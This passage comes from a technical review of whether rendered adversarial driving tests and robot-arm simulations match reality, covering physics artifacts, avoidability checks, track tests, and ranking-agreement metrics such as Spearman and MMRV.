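If a tester suspects a specific artifact, such as a hole in the attacking car's door, they can repair it and repeat the run. Researchers who test robot arms have developed this kind of audit in much more detail. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from HUGSIM's, found in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that a physics engine was turning successes into failures. In one episode, a robot puts a can in a basket and lets go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out, and the benchmark counts a failure.

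SimuGuard records every physics step and can replay an episode exactly. One test replayed the robot's recorded commands to find out whether a jump decided the outcome. It limited how fast the physics engine could push the thrown object out of an overlap, from 0.1 seconds before the jump to 0.2 seconds after it. The test covered two robot policies, LingBot-VA and HyVLA, on five tasks with containers. Of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with a jump, 21 became successes. A thrown object sometimes lands in the right place, so some successes also depended on a jump, and 10 of the policy's 19 successes with a jump became failures. LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. For HyVLA, four failures became successes and three successes became failures, so its success rate rose only from 90.0% to 91.0%. The same limit changed no outcomes in 133 control episodes without a jump.

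The benchmark's own demonstrations failed in the same way, and a flaw in a learned policy cannot explain those failures because the demonstrations are scripted and use exact object positions. On the can task, 16 of 22 failed demonstrations contained a jump, and 13 of those 16 passed with the limit on.

Replaying the robot's commands is a fair test because the physics engine moves the can after the robot has acted. In a driving test, a rendering artifact affects the policy's decision, so replaying its old steering commands would only reproduce the crash. The tester instead has to replay the run until just before the artifact appears, repair the image, and let the policy decide again.

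Testing whether a simulator repair prevents a failure requires a control run without the repair, because a policy with any randomness may do better the second time anyway. Zhou and colleagues let LingBot-VA take over one second before the jump in 21 failed episodes. Ten succeeded with the simulator unchanged and 15 with a cap on the object's speed, so without the control, the cap would have seemed responsible for all 15 successes.

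A repair can also change the task. Keeping the limit on for the whole episode lowered LingBot-VA's success on one basket task from 90% to 50%. Similarly, in driving, a repair model could make the attacking car cleaner and easier to recognise than a real car in poor light, which would hide genuine failures.

Zhou and colleagues traced the jumps to a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection, which made the engine register an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and the basket wall when they weren't touching. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes instead of 89, and none contained a jump. Its results on 39 other tasks barely changed (719 successes out of 780, against 721 before). Fixing the cause is much better than correcting scores afterwards, but rendering flaws rarely have such a simple cause.

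### Adding the artifact on purpose

The reverse experiment starts with real photographs in which a car stops ahead or cuts in. The tester adds the suspected flaw to the car, such as a torn outline or unlit brake lights, and checks whether the policy's plan changes. Gradually increasing the damage shows how much is needed to change the plan. If the renderer typically tears 5% of a car's outline and the policy still brakes with 40% torn, the tear probably didn't cause the crash.

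Lindström and colleagues trained a model to add radiance-field flaws to photographs, and it could supply damage that affects the whole image. Reproducing flicker requires a sequence of frames. The main limitation is that recorded drives contain few close encounters, and those are milder than an attack.

### Was there a way out?

A crash is weak evidence about the policy if no driver could have avoided it. *SaFeR* (2026) treats an attack as valid only if a competent policy could still get through it. Testers can check this in several ways.

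The simplest is a formula. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had at least 5 m of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

d_stop = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

where v is its speed in metres per second, 6.5 m/s² is the assumed braking limit and 1.5 m is a safety margin. At 10 m/s this gives 9.2 m. The formula allows no time to react. Half a second's delay would add 5 m, so some of the collisions it calls avoidable would not be avoidable in practice.

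*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) includes the delay in its definition. The ego vehicle must keep driving as it did before the attack until a set release time. From then on, there must be a path that stays on the road and avoids contact with other vehicles, except one that hits the ego vehicle from behind. The software finds this path using the attacking vehicle's future movements, which no driver would know, so the method also tests a fixed braking response that doesn't use this information.

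An escape path shows that a crash was avoidable, but not whether the policy or the renderer caused it, because the check for a path uses exact positions rather than the rendered images. If a rule could avoid the crash using only detections from those images, that would show both that the crash was avoidable and that the images contained enough information to avoid it.

### Staging some of the attacks

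Driving the attack on a closed track, with a soft target in place of the other car, is the only check that measures R₁ itself. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes such a test of Apollo, an open-source driving system, although its simulation didn't use neural rendering. The researchers staged two scenarios that had failed in simulation. Five of the eight runs were unsafe, and in one of them the car braked, crept forward several times and hit the pedestrian dummy.

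The smallest distance to the pedestrian varied widely between runs, from 3 to 14 m in one scenario. Another scenario had been safe in simulation, with a gap of 5.85 m, but on the track the car came within 1.94 m. One clean track run is therefore weak evidence that a simulated failure was false. A policy that fails five times in eight will pass a single run 37.5% of the time and two in a row 14% of the time.

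Hundreds of attacks are too many to stage, so testers have to choose a sample. A random sample of crashes gives an estimate of how many are genuine, whereas picking the most dramatic ones would favour those with the worst artifacts. Testers should also stage a few attacks that the policy survived, to find out whether the renderer hides failures.

### What a paper should report

As its basic result, a paper should report the three measurable failure rates from the same scenes, with the number of runs behind each. In closed loop R₀ is usually missing too, so the paper should instead compare the policy's plans on real and rendered images frame by frame, particularly when another vehicle is near. Confidence intervals should treat the scene as the unit. Zhao and colleagues did this by resampling their nine scenes and keeping all six runs of each together. NeuroNCAP's 2,000 runs per policy come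 from 20 situations, and treating those runs as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are.

For each attacked run, the paper should give:

- when the policy first detected the attacking vehicle reliably, and the last moment at which it could still have escaped
- whether the vehicle had a visible artifact before that moment
- what happened when the tester changed the renderer or repaired the artifact, alongside an unrepaired rerun
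- the random seed, the vehicle states and the rendered frames, so that others can repeat the run.

It should also say how many candidate attacks the tester rejected because no escape existed. Testers shouldn't simply drop runs with artifacts. When Zhou and colleagues excluded episodes with a jump, LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 83.1% to 98.0%, far above the 87.3% from their replays. Excluding runs assumes that they were no harder than the rest, but in driving the worst artifacts probably occur in the closest, most difficult encounters.

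The crash rate without artifacts is better reported as a range. Suppose a policy crashes in 60 of 100 attacked runs, and the attacking vehicle has an artifact in 50 runs, 35 of which end in a crash. If repairing the artifacts could change only those 50 outcomes, the crash rate without artifacts is between 25% (if none of the 50 crash) and 75% (if all of them do). Rerunning the repaired scenes narrows the range. If 20 of the 35 crashes still happen and 3 of the 15 safe runs become crashes, the best estimate is 25 + 20 + 3 = 48%.

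## Do results from rendered tests match other simulators and the real world?

Rendered test results can match real-world driving in three ways. They can rank policies correctly, give each policy the right failure rate, or reproduce a particular failure, in which the same policy makes the same mistake in the same situation. A company choosing between two versions of its software needs only the ranking. Estimating how often a car will crash requires the right failure rate, and an engineer looking for a bug needs the test to reproduce the particular failure.

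Suppose three policies crash in 10%, 20% and 30% of attacked scenes on the road, and in 50%, 70% and 90% of the same scenes in a simulator. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, but its crash rates are three to five times too high. This can happen when rendering makes every policy drive worse without changing their ranking.

The rates can also match when the failures are different. A policy that crashes in 20 of 100 scenes on the road might crash in a different 20 in the simulator. Urtasun (2025) gives an example with hard braking in *Simulator realism*, a post on the blog of the self-driving company Waabi. In the simulator, the vehicle might brake because it detects pedestrians who aren't there, while on the road it brakes for scraps of tyre. The amount of braking could be the same in both, but fixing the simulated problem wouldn't fix the real one.

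### Measures of agreement

The commonest measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ (x_i − x̄)² × Σ (y_i − ȳ)²]

Here x_i is policy i's result on the road, y_i is its result in the simulator, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If the pairs of results lie exactly on a rising straight line, r is 1. In the example above, the differences from the average are −10, 0 and 10 on the road and −20, 0 and 20 in the simulator, so r = 400 / √(200 × 800) = 1, even though every simulator rate is wrong.

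R², the square of r, is the share of the variation in one set of results that a linear fit on the other set accounts for. Spearman's ρ is r calculated from the policies' ranks.

*SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes for robots from video, also uses the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, takes the largest gap between its real results and theirs, and averages these gaps over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 40% of the time in reality. A simulator that swaps the first two has violations of 5, 5 and 0 points, an average of 3.3. One that swaps the last two has violations of 0, 35 and 35 points, an average of 23.3. The second average is higher because someone using that simulator to choose between the swapped policies would pick a much worse one.

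### Two renderers in one simulator

In June 2026, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* compared NVIDIA's generative renderer with NuRec, its splatting renderer, on 501 recorded scenes. Each scene ran in AlpaSim for 20 seconds with the same starting state, traffic model and vehicle physics for both renderers, so only the source of the images differed. Three of the four policies tested were versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two or one cameras. NVIDIA built the fourth from OmniDreams itself.

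The policies ranked in the same order under both renderers by total incidents (collisions plus departures from the road). The OmniDreams policy did best, followed by Alpamayo with four cameras, two and one. Most people would have guessed that a network does worse as it loses cameras, so the order of three of the four policies was predictable. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the 1-in-24 chance of two random rankings matching would suggest.

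Results also depend on the type of collision. In a related test on 574 NuRec scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision rate of 6.9% and the OmniDreams policy 4.2%. Rear collisions accounted for 5.3 and 3.0 percentage points of those rates. The policies had no rear-facing camera, so these collisions probably depend more on how well the ego vehicle's speed fits the traffic behind it than on whether the policy detects a danger in the images. The rates of frontal collision, the target of most attacks, were 1.0% and 0.9%, a difference of less than one scene.

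Policies also ranked in the same order in NVIDIA's fast reconstructions, from *Instant NuRec*, as in the slower NuRec ones. For that comparison, published in July 2026, NVIDIA ran each policy six times for 20 seconds in each of 140 scenes. The five policy configurations were VaVAM, Alpamayo R1 and the same three camera versions of Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA ranked them by the average of the collision and off-road measures. However, both kinds of reconstruction share splatting's weaknesses.

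*NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls its model "a faithful proxy of the real world" for testing policies. It argues that NuRec is fitted to real recordings, so its results should be close to reality as long as the ego vehicle stays near the recorded path. The test therefore counted only incidents within 4 m of that path. However, nobody drove the policies on those roads to check whether the results matched.

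Agreement between one company's simulators does not show that their results match real-world driving. AlpaSim supplied the same traffic, physics and controller to both renderers, so they would share any errors in those parts, such as the spins its controller can cause when a plan brakes too hard.

Neither comparison describes an attack in any of its scenes. The OmniDreams test would also need changes before it could include one, because its policies replanned only every 533 milliseconds, to match the length of the video chunks that OmniDreams generates. A car closing at 20 m/s gets 10.7 m nearer in that time. As the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, the video score (FVD) gets much worse for NuRec but stays fairly stable for OmniDreams.

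### Simulators from different teams

Policy rankings agree less well when simulators differ in more than the renderer. Lao Siji's developers tested seven policies in AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. Converting their scores to ranks gives a Spearman correlation of 0.71 between AlpaSim and Odyssey, 0.64 between HUGSIM and Odyssey, and 0.21 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM. Openpilot came third in AlpaSim and last in HUGSIM, while WA-JEPA came fifth in AlpaSim and first in HUGSIM, so a developer choosing between them would have picked a different one in each simulator. Seven policies are too few for precise correlations, and two of them had been trained in AlpaSim.

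Absolute scores also differ between simulators. In Li and colleagues' closed-loop comparison, the driving score was 0.884 in DecoupleGS (their own simulator), 0.748 in OASim and 0.682 in RealEngine. They have no closed-loop score from a real car, so we can't tell which simulator is closest to reality. This problem predates neural rendering. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes earlier research that found low agreement between two driving simulators and didn't compare either with a physical vehicle.

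### What pseudo-simulation's correlation measures

Cao and colleagues introduced pseudo-simulation in June 2025 as a substitute for closed-loop simulation that takes less computation. The NAVSIM v2 benchmark is based on it. The policy first makes a four-second plan from a real image, and a simple simulator carries out the plan without producing camera images. The policy then plans again from images rendered in advance at places the car might have reached. These places are up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver ended up, and at 5 m intervals along the road.

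Each of these second plans gets a score, which counts for more if its starting point is close to where the first plan ended. The weight is

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two points and σ² is 0.1. With distances in metres, a starting point 0.2 m away has a weight of 0.82 and one 0.5 m away has a weight of 0.29. If those were the only two, the nearer would supply 74% of the second-stage score. Multiplying the first-stage score by the second-stage score gives the final result. An average scenario takes 13 plans, while an eight-second closed-loop run takes 80.

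Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 (R² = 0.8) between this score and closed-loop results for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.83 (R² = 0.7) when they scored only a single plan.

The high correlation supports the shortcut of replacing a continuous run with two stages of planning, but it doesn't test the rendering. The closed-loop results came from nuPlan, a simulator that gives planners exact positions and road maps instead of camera images, so the 83 planners never used the rendered views. Almost half of the planners were rule-based, and some of those just continued the car's current motion. A wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to reach, so the figure might be lower for a group of policies that all drive well.

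In a separate check of the rendered images, LTF's planning score fell only slightly when they replaced real images at the recorded positions. Cao and colleagues say they don't claim a correlation with driving on real roads. The other vehicles in their test follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, and Cao and colleagues suggest adversarial traffic as one extension.

### Robot arms: right ranking, wrong rates

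Comparing a simulator with reality is much easier for robot arms than for cars, because a failed attempt does little harm. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa et al., October 2026) made this comparison on three tasks, which were moving a cup, putting tape in a box and putting a pen in a box. It tested two competing policies on each task in three scenes, for a total of nine comparisons. Each policy made 20 real attempts and 80 simulated ones per scene. Gaussian splatting supplied the background, while the robot and the objects were ordinary 3D meshes.

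The simulator was good for choosing between policies. It identified the better one in eight of the nine comparisons, and guessing would do that well only 2% of the time. But it predicted success rates poorly, with an average error of 31.4 percentage points.

The simulator ranked the two policies wrongly only for the cup task in one scene. They succeeded in 40% and 35% of real attempts but in 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated ones. The policies had eight and seven real successes, so their real ranking could be due to chance. The simulator's error of almost 39 percentage points for the second policy is much harder to explain by chance.

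Nishizawa and colleagues then deliberately damaged the backgrounds without changing the objects or physics. They cut holes in the ceiling, added floating blobs above the table, or warped the table's surface. Warping left the agreement at eight out of nine, but each of the two holes and each of the three sets of blobs reduced it to seven.

The same comparison, the tape task in one scene, changed every time. In the undamaged simulation, the two policies performed almost equally, with 15 and 14 successes in 80 attempts. With the smaller ceiling hole, they had 1 and 9 successes, which reversed their ranking and made the difference look statistically significant.

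In one pen task, the better policy's successes fell from 25 to 7 with the larger ceiling hole, while the other policy's rose from 1 to 4. The ranking stayed the same, but the remaining gap could easily be chance. Neither policy needs the ceiling to move a pen, but it appears in the images because the robot's wrist cameras have very wide lenses. A driving policy with wide-angle cameras might be equally sensitive to a flaw in a building or the sky.

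Reconstructing the background from fewer photographs could do more harm. With one view per video frame instead of nine, the simulator still matched reality in eight comparisons. When the team also removed a random 30% of the frames, it matched in six.

They also tested whether standard image scores could be used to detect wrong rankings. The best score, a measure of structural similarity, was correct in 32 of 45 cases, whereas simply assuming that the ranking was always right would have been correct in 35.

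The damage in the experiment affected only the background, and the objects the robot had to handle always had complete models. The experiment therefore didn't test the error that matters most in a driving attack, flaws in the attacking vehicle itself. Rendered attacks often have such flaws, which could affect rankings more than holes in the background do.

### Replaying known failures

*X-World 1.6* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, comes closest to measuring whether a simulator reproduces particular failures. X-World is a generative model that produces video for seven cameras in closed loop. To replay a failure, XPeng starts with a recording of the moments before it, then lets the policy drive in generated video.

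Reviewers compared replays from versions 1.0 and 1.6 with the original case, using the same scene and policy version for both. They judged only the policy's behaviour, not video quality. Version 1.6 reproduced the failure more faithfully than 1.0 in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4% and less faithfully in 3.6%.

XPeng adds the shares of improved and comparable cases to get 96.4%, and warns that this isn't a success rate. A case counts as comparable even if versions 1.0 and 1.6 both failed to reproduce the crash. The results therefore don't show whether the model reproduces most failures or very few.

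XPeng also compared the policy's predicted paths on generated video with its predictions on the corresponding real video. The average distance between their endpoints was 20.9% smaller with version 1.6 than with version 1.0, and the share of cases with endpoints less than 2 m apart rose by 9.4 percentage points. XPeng doesn't give absolute values for either measure. Internal road testers noticed better driving from a policy trained in X-World, but the company gives no road-test figures.

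Even a high absolute rate would leave attacks partly untested, because the cameras never recorded an invented attack, whereas they did record at least the start of each known failure.

### A real car on a Munich street

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared driving in rendered scenes with driving a real car. The comparison used a 450 m residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars that narrowed the lane. The policy was DAVE-2, a network that steers from a single front camera, and a separate controller kept the car at 20 km/h.

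Researchers rebuilt a real street in CARLA and ran a driving policy there with images from either CARLA's own graphics or Gaussian splatting fitted to a recording of the street. The policy drove three times in each simulated setting and three times on the real street.

| | Real car | Gaussian splatting | CARLA graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
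| Time outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |
| Average steering jitter | 1.167 rad/s | 0.867 rad/s | – |

With CARLA's graphics, the car left the road twice and hit a parked car once, all in the first quarter of the route. A tester who relied on those runs would have blamed the policy for failures that the images caused. Splatting removed these failures, and the failure rate then matched the rate in the real world.

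In the splatting runs, the simulated car's path still didn't match the real car's. The simulated car was outside the corridor at about two-thirds of the measured positions, by an average of 0.49 m. The Fréchet distance between the two paths was 2.22 m. This is the largest gap between two points moving from start to finish, one along each path, with their timing chosen to keep that gap as small as possible. The simulated car also steered more smoothly than the real one.

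Half a metre did no harm on this street, but it would matter in a cut-in. Jannussi and colleagues included only parked vehicles, so they couldn't test cut-ins. Three runs are also too few to establish a failure rate.

### Waabi's realism score

Waabi has published the highest figure for agreement between simulated and real driving. In March 2025, Urtasun reported that the company's simulator, Waabi World, had a realism score of 99.7%. Waabi recreates a real drive in the simulator, including the other vehicles' behaviour, the weather and the road. It then runs the same software release in closed loop and compares the vehicle's path with the one it drove on the road:

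realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

This is a better test than comparing two renderers because one of the two paths comes from a real vehicle. It also compares individual drives instead of overall failure rates.

The score is hard to interpret, though, because Waabi doesn't say in the post what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, a simulated vehicle could be an average of 1.5 m from the real vehicle's position over a 500 m drive and still score 99.7%. An average can also hide a serious failure, since 99 perfect runs and one that scored 70% would also average 99.7%. Waabi describes its paired tests as extensive but doesn't say how many it ran.

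The five examples in the post are lane changes, a motorway exit and merging traffic, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. All are ordinary manoeuvres that the vehicle had already handled safely on the road. The scores support using the simulator for drives like these, but they are much weaker evidence for using it when a car follows an invented path.

### Rendered attacks and real vehicles

No published study appears to have repeated a rendered attack with real vehicles. A partial exception is a test in which a radio-controlled car veered off course when a monitor in its view displayed a coloured pattern. That attack relied on the pattern's appearance, and nothing drove towards the car.

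Waabi's July 2025 post *Mixed Reality Testing Pushes the Boundaries of AV Safety* describes the closest equivalent with a full-size vehicle. Waabi's driving system controls a real vehicle on a closed track while a version of the company's simulator runs on board. The simulator alters the live sensor readings within milliseconds to add simulated vehicles that react to the real one.

A tester could use this to stage a dangerous cut-in without risking a crash. The brakes, tyres and computing delays would be real, which would remove the errors of a bicycle model and a simulated controller. But the attacking vehicle would be rendered. If the system failed to brake, the tester would know that the test vehicle would have hit the rendered one, but not whether a real car in the same place would have been easier to detect.

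Comparing rendered tests with the real world requires a physical target, and track tests of Apollo show that the comparison is difficult even with one. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists several causes of disagreement between simulation and track tests that are unrelated to image quality. Satellite positioning errors can shift the starting point, the mechanism that releases the pedestrian dummy can be imprecise, and the driving software can run at a different speed on the car's computer.

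To reduce these differences, the researchers ran five new simulations of each test, using values measured from the track run. The simulated and real paths overlapped considerably, but the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't account properly for a slight uphill slope.

Anyone who stages a rendered attack on a track could use the same method, recording the paths both vehicles actually drive and rendering those instead of the planned ones. Otherwise, a target vehicle that set off a quarter of a second late could make a good renderer look inaccurate.
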